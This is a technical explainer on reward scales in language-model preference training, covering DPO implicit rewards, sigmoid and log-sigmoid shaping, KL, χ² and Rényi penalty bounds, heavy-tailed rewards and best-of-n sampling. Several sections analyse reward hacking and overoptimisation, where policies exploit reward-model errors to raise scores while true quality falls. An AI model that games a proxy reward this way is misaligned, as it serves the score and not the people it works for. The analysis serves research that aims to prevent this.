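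Collecting more labels per pair can keep the fitted reward difference finite. If a pair is fitted independently of the others and one response wins a times and loses b times, the fitted difference is log(a/b), which is finite unless the vote is unanimous. With five labels and at least one dissent, it can't exceed log 4, or about 1.4. But unanimity is common where preferences are strong, so repeated labels help least for the pairs whose rewards differ most. Five labellers all agree 21% of the time if each prefers the better response with probability 73%, and 97% of the time if that probability is 99.3%.

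One could instead add half a vote to each side of every pair. The fitted difference from k labels is then at most log(2k + 1), or 1.1 for a single label. The estimate is always finite, but it is no longer the maximum likelihood estimate, and it underestimates strong preferences unless k is large.

### DPO's implicit reward

DPO's implicit reward, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), cannot exceed β·log(1/π_ref(y|x)), since π(y|x) is at most 1. It has no lower bound, because it falls to minus infinity as π(y|x) goes to zero.

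For one trained network it is still finite. If every logit (the score for a possible next token) lies between −B and B and the vocabulary has V tokens, then each token has a probability of at least e^(−2B)/V. For a response of T tokens, the implicit reward therefore has a size of at most

β·T·(2B + log V),

provided that the reference policy's logits obey the same limit. With β = 0.1, T = 500, B = 30 and V = 128,000 this is about 3,600. Unlike the bound for a linear head, it grows with the length of the response.

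DPO training strongly pushes the implicit reward towards extreme values. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset where each response appears in only one pair and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that, for any β above zero, every global minimiser of the DPO loss makes the implicit reward difference infinite on every training pair. A larger β slows the approach to this solution, but the difference still diverges. A separate parameter for each response is a crude assumption, but Fisch and colleagues argue that it is closer to reality than it looks, since real datasets have one or a few labels per pair and policies have far more parameters than there are pairs.

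They also show that the difference becomes infinite, and a policy minimises the loss in the limit, as long as the rejected responses lose all their probability and each preferred response keeps some, however little. Suppose π_ref gives both responses in a pair a probability of 0.01, and training reduces the preferred one to 10⁻⁴ and the rejected one to 10⁻⁵⁰. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward difference is 10.6 and the loss on the pair is about 0.00003. The preferred response has still become a hundred times less likely, and the probability that both responses lost can go to responses that no labeller saw.

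Fisch and colleagues analyse this for a toy policy that draws each word independently, ignoring order. Suppose labellers prefer "a short clear note" to "a long clear note". The responses differ by one word, so training raises the probability of "short", lowers that of "long" and leaves the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged. In the limit, the policy writes "short short short short", and the preferred response has almost no probability left. The preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar, so stopping training early enough to prevent this for similar pairs may leave dissimilar pairs underfitted.

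One way to avoid infinite implicit rewards is to bring back an explicit reward model and train the policy to match it. For any two responses, the loss is the squared difference between the explicit reward gap and the implicit one. If the explicit rewards are finite, the policy that fits them gives positive probability to every response that π_ref does. However, the explicit model is trained on the same labels, so its scores stay moderate only to the extent that early stopping or regularisation limits them.

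IPO amounts to a special case in which the target reward is 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, so the target for the fitted difference is 1 however certain the label is. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits this squared loss with controlling the size of the implicit reward. The survey calls the loss bounded, but a squared error can grow without limit. The loss does control the reward in the sense that the difference that minimizes it is finite.

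A second remedy adds γ·KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the loss. This is the reverse of the usual penalty, with π_ref in first place, and it acts directly on the implicit reward, because

β·KL(π_ref ‖ π) = −(average implicit reward under π_ref).

At π = π_ref, the DPO loss is log 2 and the penalty is zero, so the penalty is at most log 2 where their sum is minimized. The average implicit reward is then at least −β·log 2/γ, or −0.69 when β and γ are both 0.1. Individual responses can have much lower implicit rewards. For a single prompt, a response that π_ref gives with probability p has an implicit reward of at least −β·(1 + log 2/(γ·p)), which is about −69 for p = 0.01 and the same β and γ.

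Fisch and colleagues tested both remedies on a summarisation task, using preference data in which they varied how often the longer summary won. When the data strongly favoured longer summaries, distillation, and especially its pessimistic version, did significantly better than DPO and IPO. On unbiased data, the methods performed similarly. The experiments are more informative about robustness to biased labels than about the size of the rewards, which the researchers didn't vary separately.

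### What measurements show

Published score ranges for the reward models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. One reason is that benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) points out. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all of a model's scores would not change its place on a leaderboard. The paper also describes it as common practice to normalise scores before comparing models, which removes the information needed to determine R_max.

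Their theory assumes rewards between −1 and 1, and they say that any bounded interval would do. This is right for their purpose, because they study how fast policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, raises a reward that is already given. Multiplying that reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the KL weight and the speed of training. Their analysis of the policy involves no Bradley–Terry probabilities, so nothing fixes the reward's scale. In a theorem about learning the reward from comparisons, those probabilities do fix the scale, so the choice of interval matters.

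The most direct measurements come from Kwa and colleagues, who tested whether reward models have heavy upper tails. If they do, a policy can earn a very high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. They studied two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. In one test, they scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. In another, they used Starling to score 16,000 strings of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 7B-chat had generated from five random starting tokens.

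The Pythia model's scores on random strings looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama-generated strings. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the other diagnostics were also consistent with a light tail. (Llama 7B-chat is listed as the scorer of the random strings in the method description, but the plots are labeled Starling. The plots are presumably right, since Llama 7B-chat is a language model and doesn't output rewards.) Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the Llama-generated strings because a language model is a more realistic starting policy than a random string generator.

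A sample like this provides very little information about extreme scores, though it describes typical responses well. From 16,000 draws, one can say with 95% confidence that a new string has at most about a 0.02% chance of beating the highest score seen, but R_max must also bound the scores of any strings that do beat it. Assuming a normal distribution does not give a useful bound either. With Llama's vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁶⁰⁰ strings of 133 tokens, and if the scores of random strings were exactly normal, the highest would lie about 52 standard deviations above the mean.

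Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, while the language model's own output averaged 0.33. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, or about −10 per token, which is roughly that of a string of tokens picked at random. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. They report the gain in average reward as 0.02571, but 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) is about 0.019. With either figure, the gain is too small to justify so large a divergence, as they conclude.

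The best string found scored 1.9 above the average, which gives some support for an R_max of 5 or less, but the search covered a tiny part of the space and looked only for high scores. R_max is the width of the whole range, including the worst responses, and Starling's scores on Llama-generated strings have a longer tail on the low side.

Training a policy against a reward model is another way to find high scores. In one experiment with a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Fu and colleagues capped the reward during PPO training at values such as 5. The caps reduced reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls. A cap can change training only if scores reach it, so the uncapped policy presumably scored above 5. Since the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, we cannot tell from this how wide the range of scores was.

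Agreement between human judges is an indirect check on the true rewards. Two of the paper's authors judged 200 pairs of responses, one from the trained policy and one from the reference model, and agreed on 78% of them. This is well above the maximum of 61% under R_max = 1, and would imply a reward difference of about 1.9 if all pairs were equally hard. The two judges could also declare a tie, which may account for some of the agreement, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with a range of 1. A range of 5 seems compatible with everything measured so far, but this is weak support because none of these measurements could have revealed a much wider range.

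### Rewards that developers bound on purpose

Developers can impose a limit on the reward model's scores before training the policy. Fu and colleagues compare several ways to do this. Clipping replaces any score outside μ ± s with the nearer end of that interval, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation. Min-max scaling maps the running minimum to 0 and the running maximum to 1. Standardising, which subtracts μ and divides by s, is often grouped with these methods but imposes no limit, because an outlier ten standard deviations from the mean is still ten standard deviations away afterwards.

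Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a smoother transformation from a definition of success. They call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to some reference response y_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)). If the aim is a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) times that probability to the power 1/β, the solution formula shows that the reward must be

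u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)).

This log-sigmoid reward can't exceed zero, but it has no lower limit. Far below the reference it behaves like the raw score, and above the reference it flattens out. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues (2024) doubt that a learned model can reliably tell such responses apart, so they prefer the smaller factor.

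Fu and colleagues use the preference probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)), averaged over one or more reference responses, as the reward. They call this method Preference as Reward (PAR). The shaped reward always lies between 0 and 1.

The next table shows how the difference in reward between two responses whose raw scores are 3 apart depends on where those scores lie relative to the reference.

| Reward used | Raw scores −8 and −5 | Raw scores 0 and 3 | Raw scores 5 and 8 |
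|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clipped to between −2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 2.99 | 0.64 | 0.006 |
| Sigmoid | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.006 |

All three transformations give nearly the same reward to a very good response and an excellent one. Clipping and the sigmoid also compress the differences between very bad responses, while the log-sigmoid preserves them. A developer who cares about the difference between a poor answer and a dangerous one is better served by the log-sigmoid or a low reference.

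Saturation can also slow training. Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient needs time at least of order V^(−1/3) to raise the expected reward by a given amount, where V is the variance of the reward model's scores under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. For two equally likely responses with raw scores of 5 and 8, the sigmoid reduces the variance by a factor of about 220,000, which multiplies V^(−1/3) by about 60. Centring prevents this at the start of training, because the policy's responses score about the same as the reference at that point, and their centred scores fall where the sigmoid is steepest.

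Centring is also necessary because a non-linear function makes the policy depend on the arbitrary constant in a prompt's scores. When Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the log-sigmoid without centring, performance was worse than with the raw score. Centring without the log-sigmoid had no effect, as the solution formula predicts.

### Evidence for bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues trained the same Gemma 2 model with PPO for one epoch under each transformation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they measured how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to the reference model's, after correcting for length. They also reported scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

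| Reward used | Limits | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw | None | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised | None | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped | Moving | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Min-max | 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | Above only | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 5.06 |

They conclude that rewards should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. The table supports bounding rewards less clearly than it seems to, because clipped rewards are bounded and did as badly as raw ones. This may be because the clipping limits rise with the policy's average score, so the policy can always gain by pushing that score higher.

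At any moment, standardising and min-max scaling are both increasing linear functions of the raw score. They differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, and by the factor they divide by. Dividing the reward by k has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL weight β by k. Min-max scaling divides by the range of the scores, which is at least twice the standard deviation and usually several times larger, so it amounts to a heavier KL penalty. The difference in win rate, 67% for min-max scaling against 0.03% for standardising, must therefore come from the scale of the reward rather than its shape. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw scores. All the runs in the table appear to use a weight of 0.005, which favours whichever method shrinks the reward most.

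Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty by training with many KL weights and comparing policies at the same distance from the reference model. At every distance, the log-sigmoid reward gave higher win rates than the raw one, according to two judges. The resulting policies also relied less on shortcuts that the reward model overrated, such as formatting answers as lists or advising the user to consult a professional. Their experiments used a small policy and a reward model of only 220 million parameters, but their comparison is fairer than that of Fu and colleagues. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the same transformation fell below the reference model's win rate, which is harder to explain, though their use of a single KL weight and a single checkpoint may be part of the reason.

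The advantage of sigmoid shaping also varies with the model and the algorithm. PPO with raw scores collapsed within a few thousand steps on the larger Gemma 2 model and on Llama 3.1, while the shaped versions stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B, both versions improved steadily. The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic (the network that PPO trains to predict future reward). This fits the explanation that large rewards mainly destabilise the critic. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that shaping does little for the best checkpoint of a run, so its benefit is a longer period in which training can safely be stopped.

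The paper's supporting theorem bounds the variance of the total discounted reward by 1/(1 − d)², where d is the discount factor. With the paper's value of 0.999, the bound is one million, which is too loose to explain anything. But the shaped reward arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1, so its own contribution to the variance is at most 1/4, although the KL term may add to that.

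### Guarantees for a shaped reward

Squashing the scores after fitting them does not by itself repair a theorem about the original reward. Labellers still respond to r⋆, and if its differences are large, the comparisons still reveal little about their size. But sigmoid shaping changes what the learner has to estimate. Average the shaped reward over reference responses y' drawn from π_ref, and define

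u⋆(x,y) = E_y'[σ(r⋆(x,y) − r⋆(x,y'))],

with û defined from r̂ in the same way. The error û − u⋆ is now an average error in preference probabilities, which the Hellinger bound controls directly. The step that divided by the slope of σ drops out, and κ with it. Following the rest of the earlier proof with u in place of r gives

regularised gap ≤ (2C/β)·log(|R|/δ)/n,

where the gap now counts the probability of beating a response from π_ref instead of the original reward. Because u lies between 0 and 1, C = e^(1/β) is always enough. With β = 1 and log(|R|/δ) = 20, about 1,100 comparisons guarantee a gap of 0.1, and the raw rewards can be as large as they like.

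The argument still depends on realizability and a finite class, and it changes the goal to something close to IPO's win probability, which barely distinguishes between the best responses. The bound is also vacuous at the KL weights developers use. For example, e^(1/β) is about 10⁸⁷ at β = 0.005, the weight in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

The log-sigmoid reward likewise limits how far the policy can move, even when the raw score is unbounded. Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest setting the reference value at the 85th percentile of the scores of responses from π_ref, so about 15% of those responses score at least as high. For each of them, e^(u/β) is at least (1/2)^(1/β), and it is at most 1 for any response. The policy's ratio to π_ref is therefore at most 2^(1/β)/0.15, which is about 13 for β = 1 and 6,800 for β = 0.1.

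### Correct-or-incorrect rewards

For some tasks a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with the known numerical solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. The reward is then 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, with no need for a reward model or comparisons. Rewards are therefore non-negative, with R_max = 1. The learner observes the reward directly, so κ is irrelevant, and results for observed rewards between 0 and 1 apply without rescaling.

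The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves it 99.6% of the time. The relative probabilities of two correct answers stay as they were under π_ref, since a clear proof and a muddled one get the same reward if both are correct.

Such a coarse reward can slow training, even though the checker makes no mistakes. Its variance is p(1 − p) when the policy succeeds with probability p, which is close to zero for problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Razin and colleagues show that progress is slow when the reward has low variance on the training prompts.

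A bounded reward can also fail to match the true objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Clipping that reward would remove any incentive to take account of very large gains and losses, which may matter more than all the others. Fu and colleagues cite work showing that an automatic checker that rewards only the final answer can reward invalid reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

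## What happens to KL-penalty guarantees when rewards are unbounded

Developers penalise KL divergence from π_ref to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. This works only if every policy close to π_ref in KL divergence also has an expected reward close to that of π_ref. A known reward range ensures this, but the ranges that can be proved for neural reward models are often too wide to be useful. A better guarantee uses the tail of the reward distribution under π_ref, which describes how often responses sampled from π_ref get extreme scores. Bounded rewards are a special case. If the upper tail is heavy, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the expected reward stays close to that of π_ref.

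### How much reward a KL divergence allows

By the substitution that gave the formula for π_r, the penalised objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_r). The last term is never positive, so for every policy π and every β > 0

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ β·log E_ref[e^(r/β)].

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Let μ be the average reward under π_ref. Subtracting μ from both sides and rearranging gives

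E_π[r] − μ ≤ β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β·log E_ref[e^((r−μ)/β)].

The inequality holds for any β, whatever weight was used in training, so we can choose the β that makes the right-hand side smallest.

A reward is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s² if log E_ref[e^(λ(r−μ))] ≤ λ²s²/2 for every λ. With λ = 1/β, the right-hand side is then at most β·KL + s²/(2β). The best choice is β = s/√(2·KL), which makes the two terms equal and gives

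E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2s²·KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves this inequality, writing σ for s, and shows that the same limit applies to losses. If rewards under π_ref are normally distributed with variance s², the KL-optimal policy reaches the limit. Its average reward exceeds that of π_ref by s²/β, at a divergence of s²/(2β²). Earlier experiments had found that the reward model's score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh concludes that this limit comes from the reward's tail under π_ref, and that no training algorithm could exceed it.

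To recover the bounded case, let ψ(λ) = log E_ref[e^(λ(r−μ))]. Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative at λ is the variance of r under a policy proportional to π_ref·e^(λr). A reward in [0, R_max] has a variance of at most R_max²/4 under any policy. Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²·R_max²/8, so s is at most R_max/2 and

E_π[r] − μ ≤ R_max·√(KL(π ‖ π_ref)/2).

For bounded rewards, Mroueh uses Pinsker's inequality, which replaces s with the largest absolute reward. If the rewards lie in [0, R_max], the resulting limit is twice as large as it would be if they were first shifted to [−R_max/2, R_max/2].

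The bounded version is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2, because its limit is then at least R_max, which no policy's gain can exceed anyway. The tail version can remain useful at much larger divergences. For example, with gains of 1, the linear head in the previous section gives scores between −64 and 64, but if hidden states pointed in random directions, the scores would be sub-Gaussian with s = 1. At a KL divergence of 10, no policy could then raise its expected score by more than 4.5, whereas the range alone allows an increase of up to 128.

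Somewhat heavier tails weaken the guarantee but don't eliminate it. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails can shrink as slowly as an exponential, Mroueh's limit is √(2s²·KL) + c·KL, where c is the scale of the exponential part. For example, if rewards under π_ref have the tail e^(−t), then s = c = 1, and a gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of 7.6. At that divergence, the gain for a normal reward with the same variance is at most 3.9.

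### Heavy tails

A reward is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. E_ref[e^(r/β)] is then infinite for every β, so the sum Z(x) diverges, the formula for π_r no longer defines a policy, and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no upper bound on the gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a small KL divergence from a heavy-tailed distribution does not limit how large the mean can be. For any such distribution with a finite mean, they construct another with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

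Suppose that under π_ref a reward exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for every t above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance 0.75. It exceeds 10,000 with probability 10^(−12). Let a policy raise this probability to 10^(−3), scaling all rewards above 10,000 up by one factor and all others down by another. Rewards above 10,000 average 15,000, so the mean reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence is

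10^(−3)·log(10^9) + 0.999·log(0.999) ≈ 0.02.

A sub-Gaussian reward with a variance factor of 0.75 could gain at most 0.17 at this divergence. Raising the threshold makes the same gain even cheaper:

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it: π_ref, then π | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence | Sub-Gaussian limit | χ²-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6), 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 10⁴ |
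| 10⁴ | 10^(−12), 10^(−3) | 15.0 | 0.020 | 0.17 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁶ | 10^(−18), 10^(−5) | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 10⁸ |

The general proof uses the same construction. It raises the probability that the reward exceeds t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean reward when t is large. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P_ref(r > t)). Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the mean reward can increase by any amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily small.

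Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions of rewards to policies that choose actions, such as a language model choosing tokens. It applies when each action leads to a known next state and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions because each step appends a token and the reward model scores the finished text. The proof multiplies the probabilities of all texts scoring above t by a common factor, so the KL divergence between the text distributions equals that between the reward distributions. Setting each next-token probability to its conditional probability under the new text distribution then gives a policy that produces exactly that distribution.

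### Proxy reward, true utility and error

The theorems so far concern the proxy reward, which is the score the policy maximises. Kwa and colleagues write it as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. Their Theorem 2 shows that for a light-tailed quantity, a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded mean, and the gain in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality also implies both results. Its right-hand side is finite for some β, and we can make it as small as we like by choosing a large β and then a small divergence.

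Now suppose that V has light tails but X makes U heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, some policies have an enormous expected proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, and by Theorem 2, their expected utility is hardly above that of π_ref. In the example, the average score rises from 1.5 to 16.5 although the policy changes only about one response in a thousand. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because such a policy need not be harmful. It behaves almost exactly like π_ref, so training has achieved almost nothing.

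Training may not find such a policy. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy on responses it has sampled, and only one in 10^12 responses from π_ref has a reward above 10,000. Even a reward above 100 appears only once in a million responses. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are just one family of high-reward policies and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow.

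Strictly speaking, no reward model has a heavy tail, because its finite set of possible inputs gives its scores a maximum. But this makes little difference unless the maximum is small. With the tail in the example cut off at 100,000, moving the same probability above 10,000 still raises the mean by almost 15 at a KL divergence of 0.02. The bounded-reward guarantee now applies, but at that divergence it only limits the gain to about 9,900. It also implies that a gain of 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 4.5 × 10^(−8), so the divergence can no longer get arbitrarily close to zero, but this minimum is too small to notice in practice.

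### Light-tailed errors

If errors have light tails, optimising the proxy can improve true utility. Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues shows that the expected utility of the KL-optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero, provided that X and V are light-tailed and independent under π_ref, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. The independence condition appears only in the text around the theorem.

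The printed proof of Theorem 4 assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but a simple proof follows from the independence of the error X and the true utility V. The optimal policy weights each response by e^(U/β) = e^(X/β)·e^(V/β). Because X and V are independent, the factor for X does not affect the distribution of V, which is the same as it would be if the reward model made no errors. The mean of V therefore rises without limit as β falls. The error increases the KL divergence needed for a given improvement but does not prevent the improvement.

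"Light-tailed" must mean here that the tails shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do. The exponential tail e^(−t) is not heavy, but if U has this tail, E_ref[e^(U/β)] is infinite when β is 1 or less, so there is no optimal policy whose limit we could take.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. If V and X are jointly normal, the KL-optimal policy changes expected utility by Cov(V, U)/β. Suppose that V has variance 1 and X = −2V, so that the proxy is −V. The policy then loses 1/β in expected utility, even though V and X both have light tails. The guarantee can also fail when the error is dependent on V but averages zero for every value of V. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a standard normal V and an error that has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Among responses with ever higher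 proxy rewards, the average of V approaches 1, because the highest rewards come from large errors combined with values of V near 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but utility stops improving in either case, so their point holds.

They use dependence to explain a puzzle in earlier experiments, where the true score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from π_ref, even though open reward models appear to have light tails. Mroueh obtains a similar curve by assuming that the proxy overrates the responses a truly optimal policy would favour, and that the overestimate grows with that policy's KL divergence. His upper bound on the true gain is then a square-root term minus a linear term. This describes the observed fall more than it explains it, because he assumes that the overestimate grows.

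Light tails do provide some protection without independence. Suppose that X is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s_X², and let π̂ maximise expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty. Since π̂ does at least as well on this objective as π_ref, its gain in proxy reward is at least β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the expected error rises by at most β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) + s_X²/(2β). Subtracting gives

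E_π̂[V] − E_ref[V] ≥ −s_X²/(2β).

With s_X = 0.5, the policy can lose at most 0.125 in utility when β = 1, but up to 12.5 when β = 0.01. A heavy enough penalty can thus prevent serious harm, but it does not guarantee any improvement.

The error in a proxy reward can be unbounded even when the proxy reward itself is bounded. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to disastrous responses and 0 to all others. Disastrous responses have a utility of −10⁶ and a total probability of 10^(−12) under π_ref, while all others have a utility of 0. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a disaster by e^20, or about 500 million. Disasters then occur about once in 2,000 responses and lower the average utility by about 485, at a KL divergence below 0.01. A small KL divergence limits this kind of loss only if the true utility also has a light lower tail.

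### Penalising the square of the probability ratio

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it stays small when a policy makes a very rare response merely rare. The χ²-divergence, which averages (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref, does not. Write the gain in reward as

E_π[r] − μ = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)·(r − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|E_π[r] − μ| ≤ √(χ²(π ‖ π_ref)·Var_ref(r)).

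The only condition on the tail is finite variance. In the power-law example, a gain of 15 requires a χ²-divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300. The policies in the table have χ²-divergences of 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸, far above this minimum, and these values rise as the KL divergence falls.

The inequality becomes more useful when applied to the error. Let v be the variance of X under π_ref, and train the policy to maximise E_π[U] − (β/2)·χ²(π ‖ π_ref). For any policy, the expected error changes by at most √(χ²·v), which is at most (β/2)·χ² + v/(2β). The penalty thus covers the damage that the error can do, up to a constant. Using this for both the learned policy and any comparison policy π⋆ gives

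E_π⋆[V] − E_π̂[V] ≤ β·χ²(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) + v/β.

Minimising the right-hand side over β gives 2√(v·χ²(π⋆ ‖ π_ref)). The data need to cover only π⋆, and the learned policy can be almost as good as any policy they cover well.

Huang and colleagues prove a result of this form for preference data, with v replaced by a bound on the reward model's error that shrinks like 1/n. The best β depends on how well π_ref covers the comparison policy, which a developer doesn't know. They also give a β that works for all comparison policies at once, but its bound depends more strongly on coverage.

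With the KL penalty, the same argument would use the variance factor s_X² instead of v, and s_X² can stay large even when preference data make v small. Suppose the reward model is right everywhere except on one kind of response, which it overrates by 1 and which π_ref gives once in 10,000 times. Then v is 0.0001, but the smallest valid s_X² is 0.054, more than 500 times as large. If all true rewards are 0 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the overrated response 69% of the time under the KL penalty, compared with 0.11% under the χ² penalty. All rewards in this example lie in [0, 1], so the KL penalty can be weak even when rewards are bounded.

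The χ² penalty holds back a rare response just as much when that response really is better. If the extra point in the example were deserved, the χ²-penalised policy would still give that response only 0.11% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between overoptimisation and bias.

Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's implicit reward with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). It keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can give some responses zero probability, and then the policy no longer determines their implicit rewards. The logarithm's weight can be arbitrarily small without changing the guarantee. Huang and colleagues also find that adding the reverse penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) to DPO, one of the remedies Fisch and colleagues tested, does not give a comparable guarantee unless the set of policies is convex, which they consider unrealistic for language models.

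The theorem for χPO still assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and its bound on the value gap contains a factor of e^(2R_max), which comes from estimating rewards under the Bradley–Terry model. Changing the penalty removes the need for bounded rewards when translating reward errors into policy errors, but it does not make labellers' choices more informative about the size of large reward differences.

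### Rényi divergences and sub-Weibull rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider a whole family of penalties. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α]/(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. In the power-law example with a threshold of 10,000, the KL divergence is 0.02 and D_2 is 13.8.

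The best policy subject to a limit on D_α has a different shape from the KL-optimal policy. Unless the limit is loose enough to let the policy give only top-scoring responses, the optimal ratio π/π_ref is proportional to

max(r − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where t is set so that the policy uses up the allowed divergence. Compare a response that scores 100 above t with one that scores 1 above it. For α = 2, the first response's ratio is 100 times as large, and for α = 10 only 1.7 times. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would be about 10^43 times as large.

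To bound the gain, Zhang and colleagues assume that centred rewards are sub-Weibull, meaning that for some K

P_ref(|r − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ).

Here θ = 2 gives sub-Gaussian tails and θ = 1 exponential ones, while θ below 1 allows heavy tails. For a suitable scale K of the reward, they prove that

E_π[r] − μ ≤ K·(2^(1/θ)·[D_α(π ‖ π_ref) + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on α and θ. A limit on D_α therefore keeps the proxy reward finite even for θ below 1, where a limit on the KL divergence does not.

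The theorem's constants are large, and its bound doesn't go to zero when π equals π_ref. With α = 2 and θ = 1/2, c is about 9.1, so the bound on the gain at zero divergence is about 335·K. Under the same assumption, the variance is at most 24·K², and Cauchy–Schwarz gives a bound of 4.9·K·√χ². The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is smaller until χ² reaches about 130,000, after which the theorem's bound is smaller because it grows more slowly.

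The theorem doesn't cover the example above because power-law rewards are not sub-Weibull for any θ. The tail t^(−3) eventually exceeds exp(−(t/K)^θ) however small θ is. Hölder's inequality still limits the gain if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), which for the tail t^(−3) requires α above 1.5.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling instead keeps the policy's probability ratio to π_ref at or below n, because a response can be selected only if it is among the n samples. Mroueh shows that the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most log n − (n−1)/n and its χ²-divergence at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), without needing an earlier proof's assumption that no two responses have the same reward. These limits hold however heavy the reward's tail is, but the gain in reward depends on the tail.

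Every reward distribution in the next table has a standard deviation of 1. The sub-Gaussian limit assumes s = 1, and the last column gives the Cauchy–Schwarz limit for any reward with finite variance.

| n | Sub-Gaussian limit | Normal | Exponential | Weibull, θ = 1/2 | Power law t^(−3) | Finite-variance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
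| 1,000 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
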